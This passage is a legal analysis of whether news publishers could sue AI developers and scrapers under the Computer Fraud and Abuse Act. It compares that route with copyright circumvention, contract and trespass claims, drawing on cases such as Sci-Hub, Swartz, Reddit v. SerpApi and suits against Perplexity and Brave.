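Paragraphs (B) and (C) do not require an intention to cause damage, but they do require unauthorised access, so they protect subscriber pages better than open ones. A plaintiff need not show much damage. In October 2023, up to 60,000 payment requests an hour with blank card details led Ryanair to switch off its currency conversion for two hours, along with Shield. Customers could still book flights. Bryson held that a jury could find damage on these facts, since the Act sets no minimum, and that the damage did not have to fall in the same year as the loss.

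He also let the jury attribute at least 5,000 of those requests to Booking.com on rather thin evidence. One network address had appeared both in a Booking.com reservation and in a session whose email address was later linked to thousands of failed payments. That part of the ruling might help a publisher trying to trace a disguised crawler through its logs. But a finding of damage was not enough for Ryanair, because a private plaintiff under (a)(5) must also prove the $5,000 loss.

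AI crawlers put measurable strain on websites. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images, video and other media had grown by half since January 2024, largely because of bots. Bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. Human readers tend to want the same popular pages, which Wikimedia keeps in data centres near them. Crawlers also read obscure pages in bulk, and Wikimedia's central servers have to supply those. A newspaper with a long archive faces a similar pattern.

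Higher bills alone are not damage, however. If the Courier's engineers add capacity or block the bots before readers notice anything, the site's availability has not been impaired. The Courier would have to argue that the engineers' work was a cost of responding to an offence, and if the scraped pages were free to read, it would first have to identify what offence the scraper committed.

### What a court can award

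A publisher that meets the threshold can recover compensation and ask for an injunction or other equitable relief. Section 1030(g) limits the compensation to economic damages when the claim rests on the $5,000 loss. It does not provide for a fixed sum per violation or for the winner's legal fees.

Economic damages may cover more than the costs that count towards the threshold. In *Creative Computing v. Getloaded* (2004), the Ninth Circuit read "economic damages" to include lost business and goodwill, so the Courier could try to recover its licence fees once it had proved $5,000 of other losses. But that decision predates *Van Buren*, and a judge today might limit the award to technological costs.

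Awards have been modest. In 2017, after *Power Ventures* returned to the trial court, the judge ordered Power to pay Facebook $79,640.50 and permanently banned it from accessing Facebook's site. Plaintiffs often want such a ban. McCarthy thinks Ryanair and Booking.com spent millions in legal fees arguing over $5,000 because Ryanair hoped for an order that would stop the resale of its tickets. Bryson denied Ryanair's request for the order as moot when he overturned the verdict.

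An injunction would protect a publisher against new visits to its subscriber pages but would do much less about articles a developer already has. hiQ agreed to delete its data and software as part of a settlement with LinkedIn, but a judge might doubt that an anti-hacking law justifies ordering a company to delete a trained model.

Copyright damages can be much larger. A copyright owner that registered its work in time can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proving any loss. If the Courier had registered a year of daily issues and a court treated each issue as one work, the minimum for 365 issues would be $273,750, whereas it would recover nothing for its $4,300 under the CFAA. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle the authors' piracy claims in *Bartz*. If the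 developer wins on fair use, however, the Courier would recover nothing under copyright either.

### The two-year limit

The CFAA's two-year limit for filing suit is a year shorter than copyright's, and it rules out most claims over the early training crawls. OpenAI built GPT-2's training data in 2019. If the two years run from the date of that crawl, any claim over it expired in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

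A publisher can also count the two years from when it discovered the damage, but this rule may not help if its site was never impaired. Congress wrote "discovery of the damage" and defined damage as impairment, so a developer can argue that ordinary copying causes no damage to discover and that the two years run from the copying. The Second Circuit was more flexible in *Sewell v. Bernardin* (2015), where a woman said her former boyfriend had broken into her email and Facebook accounts. It counted the time separately for each account, from when she learned that someone had tampered with it. But it also accepted that a victim who needs more than two years to trace a hacker may lose the claim.

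Newsday, for example, put all its articles behind a hard paywall that required a login in August 2022, and sued OpenAI and Microsoft in September 2026. If it had included a CFAA claim, it could have relied on the date of the act only for visits since September 2024. For visits during the first two years of the paywall, it would have needed the discovery rule.

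## When publishers have used the CFAA, and when they have not

Some publishers and sellers of information have brought CFAA claims, with some success. The best-known claims involved someone else's password, and none of the defendants was an AI developer.

### Elsevier and Sci-Hub

Elsevier, one of the largest publishers of scientific journals, sells access to its articles through its website, ScienceDirect. Universities pay for subscriptions, and their students and staff log in through the university. In 2011 Alexandra Elbakyan, a programmer from Kazakhstan, started Sci-Hub to give research papers away. When a reader asked for an article, Sci-Hub first looked for a copy in the pirate library Library Genesis. If it found none, it used a university login to fetch the article from ScienceDirect, sent it to the reader and saved a copy in Library Genesis.

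Elsevier sued Elbakyan and both sites in New York in June 2015 for copyright infringement and for violating the CFAA. Elbakyan did not mount a legal defence, but she wrote to the judge, admitting that she ran Sci-Hub and saying that a student in Kazakhstan could not pay about $32 for each of the many papers that research requires. In October Judge Robert Sweet granted a preliminary injunction. He thought Elsevier would probably win its CFAA claim, because ScienceDirect's servers were protected computers and Sci-Hub had entered them with university credentials it had no right to use.

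Sweet's reasoning about loss was weaker. He noted that between 2,000 and 8,500 Elsevier articles were reaching Library Genesis each day, and that Elsevier sold its articles for between $19.95 and $41.95 each. On those figures, a single day's copying was worth at least $39,900, far above the $5,000 minimum. But these were lost sales, which under *Nexans* should not have counted because ScienceDirect had kept running. No defence lawyer raised this objection. If one had, Elsevier could probably have met the threshold with the cost of tracing the logins.

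The case ended in June 2017 with a default judgment, which a court enters when a defendant does not defend the suit. Sweet awarded Elsevier $15 million, all of it under copyright law, at the maximum of $150,000 for each of 100 articles. On a default, the court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations, so Elsevier never had to prove how Sci-Hub got its logins. Elbakyan has said that academics donated many of them, while publishers suspect phishing. The difference could matter to a court that lets someone who borrows a login rely on the account holder's consent.

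Sweet issued the injunction about five weeks before *Valle* narrowed the CFAA in New York, and more than five years before *Van Buren*. His finding on authorisation would probably survive both decisions, since someone who enters with another person's credentials has got past a gate, as in *Cuomo*. Publishers can therefore cite the case against a developer that uses borrowed logins to take articles from subscriber pages, but it is a weak precedent because no opponent contested it.

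### Suits over borrowed passwords

Both sides litigated an older New York case, *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems v. Berkshire Information Systems* (2004). I.M.S. ran an online service that magazine publishers used to track responses to their advertising. It accused Berkshire, a competitor, of entering the service with a password that I.M.S. had issued to someone else and copying its content for a rival product. Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald let the CFAA claim go ahead. I.M.S. had alleged that the intrusion forced it to spend more than $5,000 on damage assessment and remedies, which is the kind of cost the statute lists.

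Buchwald dismissed the company's claim under copyright's anti-circumvention rule. She reasoned that Berkshire had not bypassed the password system, because it had entered a valid password, though without permission. A borrowed login could therefore support a CFAA claim but not a circumvention claim, which gives a publisher one reason to plead the CFAA even when it has copyright claims.

In *State Analysis v. American Financial Services Association* (2009), a company that sold a database tracking bills and regulations in state legislatures alleged that a trade association with a subscription had let a lobbying firm use its login. A federal court in Virginia allowed the CFAA claim against the lobbying firm, which had never had its own account, but dismissed the one against the association, which had only accessed a database it was paying to use. By this reasoning, a newspaper whose subscriber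 lent a password to an AI developer would have a CFAA claim against the developer but not against the subscriber.

In *Capitol Audio Access v. Umemoto* (2013), a federal judge in Sacramento likewise refused to dismiss a CFAA claim by the publisher of a subscription news service against people it accused of reading the service with somebody else's password. All these rulings came from trial courts before *Van Buren*, at an early stage when a judge asks only whether the allegations would amount to a violation if they were true. Even so, they fit the gates test fairly well, because each publisher had a login that kept out people without a password.

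The plaintiffs also had the advantage of knowing who the intruder was, whose password it had used and roughly when. A newspaper that sues an AI company after finding its article in a chatbot's answer typically knows none of this.

### The prosecution of Aaron Swartz

The government brought the most famous CFAA case about copied articles. The articles came from JSTOR, a nonprofit digital library of academic journals, which did not want the case. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) subscribed to JSTOR, which gave access to anyone on the campus network, including guests. In September 2010 Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist then at Harvard, connected a laptop to that network under a false name and ran a script that downloaded articles in bulk.

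JSTOR blocked the laptop's network address, and Swartz switched to another. At one point JSTOR cut off all of MIT for several days. MIT barred the laptop by its hardware identifier, which Swartz then changed. In November Swartz hid the laptop in a wiring closet and plugged it directly into the network. By Swartz's arrest in January 2011, the script had copied about 4.8 million articles and other documents, a large part of JSTOR's collection.

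Swartz returned the files to JSTOR, which settled with him and said it had no interest in further legal action. Federal prosecutors in Boston charged him anyway, with wire fraud and several violations of the CFAA. By September 2012 they had increased the number of charges to 13. Swartz died by suicide in January 2013, before the trial, and the prosecutors dropped the case. Orin Kerr wrote days later that the charges were based on a fair reading of the law at the time.

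No court decided whether Swartz's downloading was unauthorised. The facts are closer to AI crawling than those in Elsevier's case. Swartz had legitimate access to the archive through an open network, broke JSTOR's rules by automating the downloads, and then evaded blocks aimed at one machine. Under the later rulings on address blocks, a defence lawyer would have had substantial arguments about his access to JSTOR's pages, but weaker ones about the false name he used on MIT's network and his use of the closet.

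The case also changed how people saw the statute. Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden proposed "Aaron's Law", which would have removed breaches of terms of service from the CFAA. Congress did not pass it. A publisher that now uses the Act against someone who copied articles can still expect opponents to bring up Swartz.

### What publishers plead against AI companies

As of early December 2026, no publisher or database owner appears to have brought a CFAA claim against an AI developer. The closest case is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, which Amazon brought to protect its online store. Publishers have described conduct that sounds like computer intrusion, but their legal claims look narrow by comparison.

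| Suit | What the publisher alleges about access | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones and the New York Post v. Perplexity, October 2024 | Perplexity copied articles into the index behind its answers | Copyright, trademark |
| New York Times v. Perplexity, December 2025 | Perplexity ignored robots.txt and evaded a hard block | Copyright, trademark |
| Dow Jones and the New York Post's owner v. Brave, July 2026 | Brave masks its crawlers | Copyright |
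| Seattle Times and Newsday v. OpenAI and Microsoft, September 2026 | The companies' bots bypassed paywalls | Copyright, removal of copyright information, trademark dilution |
| New York Times v. Brave, November 2026 | Brave ignored requests to stop and hides its crawler's name | Copyright, Digital Millennium Copyright Act |
| Daily News, Chicago Tribune and Orlando Sentinel v. Brave, November 2026 | Brave hides its crawler's name | Copyright, circumvention, unjust enrichment |

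Bloomberg Government reported in February 2026 that neither the Times nor Dow Jones had made a CFAA claim against Perplexity. IPWatchdog describes the Times's five counts as copyright claims and claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, over false stories that Perplexity attributed to the paper. The Times later amended its complaint, and in its April motion to dismiss that version and the Chicago Tribune's, Perplexity (2026) still argued about copyright and trademarks. CNN has since sued Perplexity too, and Bloomberg Government's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* presents the suit as another copyright case. Perplexity's spokesperson responded, "You can't copyright facts", but that would not answer a CFAA claim, because the statute covers information of any kind.

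The Seattle Times and Newsday complaint alleges that the defendants bypassed the newspapers' paywalls, but none of its copyright, copyright-information or trademark dilution claims depends on a bypass. The evidence is mainly text that OpenAI's models repeated. One example is a run of 88 consecutive words from the Seattle Times's coverage of the Boeing 737 Max, published in 2019, when the site had a metered paywall. Two of the four Newsday passages concern relief money after Hurricane Maria and the fashion designer Kate Spade, which suggests that they date from 2017 and 2018, before Newsday introduced its metered paywall in January 2019. The passages may well prove copying, but they do not show that anyone got past Newsday's later hard gate.

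### The claims against Brave

Brave makes a web browser and a search engine. It also sells AI companies access to its search index of more than 30 billion pages, according to *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026). News Corp, which owns Dow Jones and the New York Post, sent Brave a cease-and-desist letter in February 2025. Brave did not reply, and sued thirteen days later. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment* (Brave Software, 2025) asked a federal court in San Francisco to declare that Brave had not infringed copyright or broken a contract, and that News Corp was misusing its copyrights. Brave did not ask for a ruling on the CFAA, so it evidently did not think it needed protection from a hacking claim.

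The two sides dropped that suit to negotiate, and Brave filed a new one in May 2026 after the talks failed. Dow Jones and the Post's owner made their claims as counterclaims in the second suit. The introduction to News Corp's *Defendants' Answer and Counterclaims* (2026) accuses Brave of "theft by a masked intruder" and says that publishers cannot detect or reliably block its crawlers. Both counts are for copyright infringement, one over the copies Brave made for its index and the other over the text it sold. News Corp had also told Brave that it was violating its terms of service, but the counterclaims include neither a CFAA claim nor a contract claim.

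On these facts a CFAA claim would have been hard to sustain. News Corp says it never objected to lawful search engines crawling its pages, and its main complaint is that Brave resold long excerpts to companies that could have bought a licence. After *Van Buren*, what a visitor does with information does not determine whether the access was authorised. News Corp also believes Brave stopped scraping its sites in about March 2025, shortly after the letter. A claim that Brave ignored the letter would therefore have had few visits to rely on, and the two-year limit would have excluded any visits before July 2024.

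The Times had somewhat better facts when it sued Brave on 2 November 2026. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said that the paper had repeatedly asked Brave to stop and that Brave had ignored it. Hours later, the publishers of the Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel filed their own suit in Manhattan. Their 69-page complaint calls Brave a "burglar" that takes publishers' content and a "fence" that sells it on (Katz 2026, *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*).

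Stanciuc lists five claims by the three newspapers: direct, contributory and vicarious copyright infringement, circumvention of technical protections, and unjust enrichment under New York law. The Times brought copyright claims and claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Rijo (2026) reports in *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers* that one count does not depend on copying and seeks the money Brave made by replacing advertisements. The publishers were therefore willing to go beyond ordinary copyright claims, but none of the reported claims is under the CFAA.

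Thomson Reuters made a similar choice in 2020 when it sued Ross Intelligence, which was building an AI legal research tool, for copyright infringement and interference with its contracts. Ross had obtained training material through a contractor, LegalEase, that used a subscription to Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database. A CFAA claim would have faced the usual difficulty that the contractor had paid for its login.

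### The class actions against OpenAI

Ordinary internet users did bring a CFAA claim against an AI developer. In June 2023, 16 anonymous plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Microsoft in San Francisco in *P.M. v. OpenAI*. They objected to the companies' collection of personal information from the web and from users of ChatGPT and connected services. The CFAA claim was one of about 15, most of them under privacy and consumer law. The plaintiffs withdrew the suit that September.

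Another group had filed a similar complaint against the same companies earlier that month, also with a CFAA count. Judge Vince Chhabria, who later dismissed the authors' computer-access claim against Meta, dismissed this suit in May 2024. He thought the complaint's length and its rhetoric about the dangers of AI made it nearly impossible to tell whether the legal claims were adequate. He allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite it, but they appear not to have done so.

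Neither case produced a ruling on whether scraping for AI training can violate the CFAA, and neither was well suited to producing one. Someone whose posts a crawler copied from a social network does not run the network's servers and would struggle to show $5,000 of technological loss. A newspaper would have less trouble on both points, so the failure of these suits is weak evidence about its chances.

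### Why publishers may leave it out

Publishers that left out CFAA claims do not seem to have explained why, so their reasons can only be inferred. The omission is puzzling because an additional count takes little work to draft, and publishers have been willing to add untested claims about trademarks and unjust enrichment.

Money is probably part of the reason some publishers have not added CFAA claims. Elsevier's $15 million award came entirely from its copyright claims, and the CFAA's loss rules exclude the subscription and licence fees that news publishers most want to recover. A CFAA claim would still mean arguing over server logs and staff hours, and publishers with registered copyrights may see that as a lot of work for a small sum.

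The age and origin of the data are bigger obstacles to CFAA claims in suits over training than in suits over live answers. When the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, the crawls behind the early GPT models were well over two years old, and some of the text had come from Common Crawl. Publishers suing Perplexity over recent visits to their own servers do not face these obstacles, at least for some of their claims, yet they also left out the CFAA. Time limits and second-hand copies therefore cannot fully explain why these publishers did not use it.

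The hiQ ruling may explain much of the rest, since many of the articles at issue were free to read in any browser, at least up to a metered limit. Lawyers can also read the Ninth Circuit's August 2026 decision on Perplexity's shopping assistant as a sign that appeals courts do not want to extend the Act to AI products. That decision came too late to explain the earlier suits, but it may have influenced those filed in September and November.

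A broad reading of the CFAA could also hurt publishers as defendants, because their lawyers and experts gather evidence by prompting chatbots, often in ways that the companies' terms forbid. In February 2024, OpenAI told the court that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The Times replied that it had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying. OpenAI did not sue over the prompts, but a publisher that argued that breaking terms makes access unauthorised would give AI companies the same argument to use against publishers. Publishers still rely on such tests. In one that Rijo describes, Brave's paid search service returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words of a Times story.

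### The press and the narrow reading

News organisations have a longer-standing interest in a narrow reading of the Act. When *Van Buren* reached the Supreme Court in 2020, a group of them filed a brief that, in effect, supported the police sergeant's reading of the statute. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Document of the Day* names the Associated Press, the Washington Post, Dow Jones and the Center for Investigative Reporting among the signatories. They argued that the lower court's broad reading chilled ordinary reporting protected by the First Amendment, and that the threat of prosecution would deter journalists from web scraping, which they called "an increasingly common data-journalism technique".

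Two of those signatories later sued AI companies over copied journalism. Dow Jones sued Perplexity, and the Center for Investigative Reporting sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2024 under copyright law. If Dow Jones had argued that scraping against a website's wishes was a computer crime, Perplexity could have quoted the 2020 brief against it.

That embarrassment would be limited, however. The brief opposed a rule that turned breaches of policy into crimes, and a publisher can hold that view and still sue someone who logs in to subscriber pages with a stolen password. The News/Media Alliance took roughly that position when it supported Amazon. If publishers were mainly worried about their own reporters, they could easily have compromised by limiting their claim to protected pages. They have not brought that claim either, which suggests that they lack evidence of logins or think other claims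 are better.

### The argument for adding the claim

The lawyer Avery Williams told Bloomberg Government, when discussing the Times's suit against Perplexity, that evading technical barriers could support a CFAA claim. The Times alleges that it blocked Perplexity's scraper outright and asked the company to stop, without success.

On those facts, a claim would avoid several of the usual problems, because the visits are recent, Perplexity's own systems allegedly made them, and the Times can look for them in its logs. The letter and the block would also help show intent. The outcome would depend largely on which pages Perplexity reached. The claim would probably fail under *hiQ* if any new visitor could open them, but it would look much more like Elsevier's if Perplexity got subscriber-only text that the Times's servers refuse to send to anonymous visitors.

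The Times could also wait to add a CFAA claim. Under the federal rules, a court can treat a later claim as part of the original complaint if it arises from the same conduct. A claim added against Perplexity in 2027 might therefore still cover visits since December 2023, two years before the Times sued. By 2027 the Times may have obtained Perplexity's crawler records through discovery, and would know whether any of the 175,000 attempts it counted in August 2025 had reached a page behind a login.

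## The claims publishers bring instead

The Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel included a circumvention claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) when they sued Brave. Like the CFAA, section 1201 concerns how someone gained access, but it is part of copyright law. Publishers can also sue over broken terms of service, over strain on their servers and under state computer-crime laws. Several of these claims are risky because copyright law displaces state-law claims that too closely resemble copyright claims.

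### The anti-circumvention rule

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 to deter piracy of DVDs, e-books and software. Its main provision forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work" protected by copyright. A measure controls access if, in ordinary operation, it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can reach the work. Circumventing it means descrambling or decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's authority. ZwillGen notes that, despite the word "effectively", courts apply the rule however weak the measure is.

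Subsection (a)(2) also bans making or providing tools for circumvention. The CFAA's only similar provision is its ban on trafficking in passwords. "Any person injured" by a violation may sue within three years, without having to show a loss of $5,000. Instead of proving what it lost, a plaintiff can choose statutory damages, which the judge sets at $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, as PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* explains.

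The fictional Millbrook Courier could prove only $4,300 of loss and so had no CFAA claim. Suppose it had put a CAPTCHA in front of its archive and GleanBot had used software to get past it 5,000 times. If a court counted each solved puzzle as one act, the minimum award, at $200 an act, would be $1 million. Reddit (2025) accused three data companies of collecting almost three billion Google results pages in two weeks of July 2025. Counting each page as an act would bring the minimum to nearly $600 billion, an absurd result that a judge would presumably avoid by counting acts another way.

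### Ziff Davis and the robots.txt file

Ziff Davis, whose sites include Mashable, CNET and PCMag, tried to use section 1201 to enforce robots.txt. It alleged that OpenAI's GPTBot had copied its pages despite instructions in the file not to. Judge Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025. He wrote that robots.txt no more controls access to a site than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. A crawler can open the page without supplying any information or going through any special process, so ignoring the file is not circumvention.

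The publisher immediately tried to add more facts, according to the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman. It alleged that OpenAI had encouraged websites to use robots.txt, had found that obeying the file hindered its own staff, and had then reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it. Stein refused the amendment as futile three days after his first ruling. The file stops a bot only if the bot's maker has chosen to make it obey, and he thought it made no difference that reputable makers do so.

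A CFAA claim would probably have the same result. The ruling is also consistent with *Healthcare Advocates*, where the Internet Archive's own software enforced the robots.txt file. Stein let Ziff Davis proceed with claims over removed copyright notices and, for the Mashable name only, trademark dilution.

### Reddit, Google and SearchGuard

Plaintiffs have had more success with claims involving software that detects bots, though not every time. Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025. When a search arrives from an unfamiliar source, Google's server sends a JavaScript challenge that an ordinary browser solves without the user noticing. Software that sends searches in bulk usually cannot solve it and gets no results. SearchGuard at first blocked SerpApi, which resells Google's results. Google alleges that SerpApi soon got around it by disguising its requests as human ones and by passing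 one browser's solved challenge to other browsers.

Reddit sued SerpApi and Perplexity in New York over the scraping of Google results that contain extracts from Reddit posts. At the end of July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case go ahead. The defendants had argued that a measure cannot control access to text that any human can read. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Engelmayer answered that Google's SearchGuard system resembles a facial-recognition lock that opens a house only to its residents. He also thought that Reddit had authorised SearchGuard, even if nobody at Reddit had approved the system itself, because Reddit's agreement with Google required Google to protect the content.

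Engelmayer treated Perplexity itself as a circumventor because it had allegedly set the parameters and run the queries with SerpApi's tool. That reasoning helps a publisher whose articles reached a developer through a hired scraper, since under the CFAA the publisher would have to argue about whether the customer or the vendor accessed its server. The suit was still pending in November 2026, when Perplexity gave up trying to use a law firm that had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

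Google filed its own suit against SerpApi in California in December 2025, and Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it on 20 July 2026. She accepted that Google had adequately described circumvention and that a plaintiff need not own the copyright. But Google had not alleged that its results pages were themselves copyrighted. She dismissed for good the claims over pages that held only links and other unprotected material, because SearchGuard protected nothing there that the rule covers. Some pages also carry a panel with licensed photographs. Google had not shown that the photographs' owners authorised SearchGuard, but she let it try again on those claims.

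In August, Google added details of its licences. According to Search Engine Journal, versions of one licence going back to 2017 require Google to make commercially reasonable efforts to protect the licensed content from outsiders. SerpApi (2026) replied that the term could just as easily mean protecting Google's internal servers from hackers. It added that Google had identified only two pictures, a 1921 photograph of Babe Ruth that is now in the public domain and a 1951 photograph of Willie Mays, and had not shown that anyone had maintained the copyright in the second.

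The judge dismissed the case again on 9 November (Novaknown, *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time*, 2026). Google had until 30 November to amend its complaint again, or the dismissal would become final (Schwartz, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, 2026). No third complaint was known as of early December.

A newspaper would avoid both of Google's problems on most of its pages, because nearly every page contains an article that the newspaper owns and it authorises its own bot blocker. For agency reports and freelance pieces, it would need the copyright owner's authority. Engelmayer would infer that authority fairly readily, while Gonzalez Rogers would want to see it in the contracts. A page of football scores or share prices might contain no copyrighted work, although it would still be "information" under the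 CFAA.

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, thinks courts should reject all such claims. In *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, Masnick (2026) argues that scraping an open website cannot be circumvention, whatever obstacles its owner puts up, and that companies are using an anti-piracy law to charge for access to the open web. Engelmayer's ruling contradicts his reading of the law, but it is one trial judge's decision on a motion to dismiss.

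### Whether circumvention must lead to infringement

Courts disagree about whether a plaintiff has to connect the circumvention to copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit, which mainly hears patent appeals, required a connection in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage door remotes. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played World of Warcraft for its users. Engelmayer thought Reddit met the stricter test, so he did not choose between the two rulings.

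The disagreement matters to publishers because a court may decide that training a model is fair use. In that case, the Federal Circuit's approach might also excuse a developer for bypassing a bot blocker to get the training text. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the developer could still owe damages for every bypass.

In *The Article III Standing Problem for AI-Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, Vandevelde, Samplin and Leopold (2026), three lawyers at the firm Gibson Dunn, argue that the Ninth Circuit's approach leaves plaintiffs open to a constitutional objection. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury, and the lawyers argue that access alone may not be one. They cite *Raw Story Media v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a New York judge dismissed a news publisher's claim over removed copyright information for lack of a concrete injury.

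Engelmayer's ruling three months later weakens the objection for anyone who sells licences. He treated Reddit's loss of a potential licence sale as an injury, because SerpApi's tool had removed Perplexity's reason to buy one. Many newspapers could allege the same harm, which the CFAA's loss rules usually exclude.

The Second Circuit may clarify in *Yout v. RIAA* whether a technical measure can control access to something the public can already see. It heard the case in February 2024 and had not decided it two years later, according to ZwillGen. Yout's service saves the audio from YouTube videos, which anyone can watch for free. Yout did not persuade the trial judge that its service circumvents no technical measure.

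### Paywalls under the two laws

A barrier that does not count as a gate under the CFAA can still be an access control under section 1201. The clearest example is a CAPTCHA or other bot test in front of a free article. The test does not check who the visitor is, but that section requires only that the visitor apply some information or process, and answering a challenge seems to qualify. On Engelmayer's reasoning, the publisher could have a good circumvention claim even though, under *hiQ*, the CFAA does not protect the article.

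The Courier's other barriers are less promising. If its server refuses GleanBot by name and the developer changes the name, the developer has arguably avoided a measure. Reddit alleged in its complaint that SerpApi used false browser names, among other methods. But the Courier's page opens under any other name, so a judge could follow Stein and say that a visitor needs no particular information to get in.

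A free-article meter that keeps its count in a cookie has a similar weakness. The Courier would say that its software requires payment after the fifth article. The developer would say that the meter works only if the visitor's browser stores the count, just as robots.txt works only if a crawler's maker chooses to obey it. A crawler that never stores cookies has done nothing active to the meter, but a program that reaches the payment screen and then deletes its cookies looks more like it is bypassing the meter.

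If the Courier's server sends the whole article and relies on a script to hide it, the claim probably fails under both laws. SearchGuard also uses JavaScript, but Google's server withholds the results until the browser answers.

Cases involving logins can have the opposite result. In *I.M.S.*, which concerned a borrowed password, Judge Buchwald let the CFAA claim proceed but dismissed the circumvention claim. A California judge disagreed with her in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010), so a publisher there could try both claims. In New York, a developer that uses a subscriber's login, or keeps using its own after the newspaper has told it to stop, is at greater risk from a CFAA claim than from a circumvention claim. If a developer only downloaded the pages from Common Crawl, the newspaper would struggle under either law, since the developer neither entered the newspaper's server nor bypassed anything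 on it.

### Terms of service and pre-emption

A contract can restrict things the CFAA cannot, including a visitor's purpose and the use of scripts. The publisher has to prove that the developer agreed to the terms and broke them, and that the breach caused harm. If it succeeds, it recovers damages for that harm or a sum fixed in the terms. In 2024, for example, X set that sum at $15,000 for every million posts scraped in breach of its limits.

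Ropes & Gray says courts usually enforce terms that visitors accept by ticking a box, but are reluctant to enforce terms that a site merely links to, unless the visitor knew or should have known about them. The Second Circuit's decision in *Register.com v. Verio* (2004) helps publishers. Verio's robots queried a database of domain-name owners every day, and each answer came with terms. Verio admitted knowing the terms, and the court held that it could not keep taking the data while denying that it had accepted them. A developer is in a similar position if its crawler returns daily after the publisher has sent the developer its terms.

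The wording of a site's terms also matters. Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data, had Facebook and Instagram accounts, so it had agreed to Meta's terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Edward Chen of the federal trial court in San Francisco held that those terms governed what Bright Data did as a user and did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out. Meta dropped the suit the next month. A newspaper could write terms that cover every visit, with or without an account, but would then have to prove that a logged-out crawler's owner had agreed to them.

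Copyright law may pre-empt a claim for breach of even a binding agreement. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces a state-law claim if the claim concerns the kind of work that copyright covers and is based on a right equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy. The claim avoids pre-emption only if it includes what judges call an extra element, one that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

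In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup went further than that test. X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, yet X was using its terms to stop others from copying them. According to ZwillGen, Alsup wrote that the claims would let X "entrench its own private copyright system" and exercise "a copyright owner's right to exclude where it has no such right". He also worried that such terms could forbid copying that fair use allows.

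The complaint about ownership applies less to newspapers, because they own most of their articles. The concern about fair use still applies, because a contract term that forbids AI training would let a publisher block training that copyright law might allow. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held in an unpublished order that copyright law displaced a lyrics website's contract claim over transcriptions that Google had allegedly copied. That may be one reason publishers, who mostly sue in New York, seldom add contract claims against AI companies.

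Reddit has done better in California with its 2025 suit against Anthropic. Reddit filed it in state court, and Anthropic had it moved to federal court on the ground that the claims were really about copyright. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that Judge Trina Thompson sent it back in an order entered on 30 March 2026. She agreed that Reddit's content is probably the kind that copyright covers. But she thought all five claims rested on more than copying, including limits on the method and purpose of access, strain on Reddit's servers and Reddit's privacy promises to its users.

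Thompson wrote as though Reddit had already proved that its user agreement bound Anthropic. Rijo points out that Thompson was relying on Reddit's allegations, and that her order settles only which court hears the case. As of September 2026 no court had ruled on the merits, and Anthropic can presumably still raise pre-emption as a defence in San Francisco Superior Court.

At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer agreed that Reddit's terms let bots onto the site but forbid scraping. That combination would have hurt Reddit in a CFAA case, but in a contract case the ban on scraping is the rule Reddit says Anthropic broke. A newspaper copying Reddit's approach would do best to base its claim on terms about automated access and request rates. It would have less of a privacy argument than Reddit, since it makes few promises to readers about its articles.

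Unjust enrichment, the claim that a defendant unfairly kept a benefit, has fared worse. Stein held that copyright law displaced it in Ziff Davis's suit. Engelmayer held the same in Reddit's suit against SerpApi, and also dismissed an unfair competition claim. The three newspapers suing Brave in New York have also pleaded unjust enrichment, and Brave will probably cite both rulings. Engelmayer let Reddit's conspiracy claim proceed because an agreement to circumvent SearchGuard is more than an agreement to copy.

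### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels once looked like the natural claim against crawlers, since a server is movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California ordered an auction-comparison site to stop sending eBay about 100,000 automated requests a day. The requests used less than 2 per cent of eBay's capacity, but the judge worried about what would happen if other companies did the same.

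The California Supreme Court tightened the rule in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a case about a former employee who sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. It held that using someone's computer system without permission is not trespass unless the use damages the system or impairs how it works. A publisher therefore needs much the same evidence as it would to show damage under the CFAA, such as slower pages or outages. Alsup also dismissed X's trespass claim against Bright Data.

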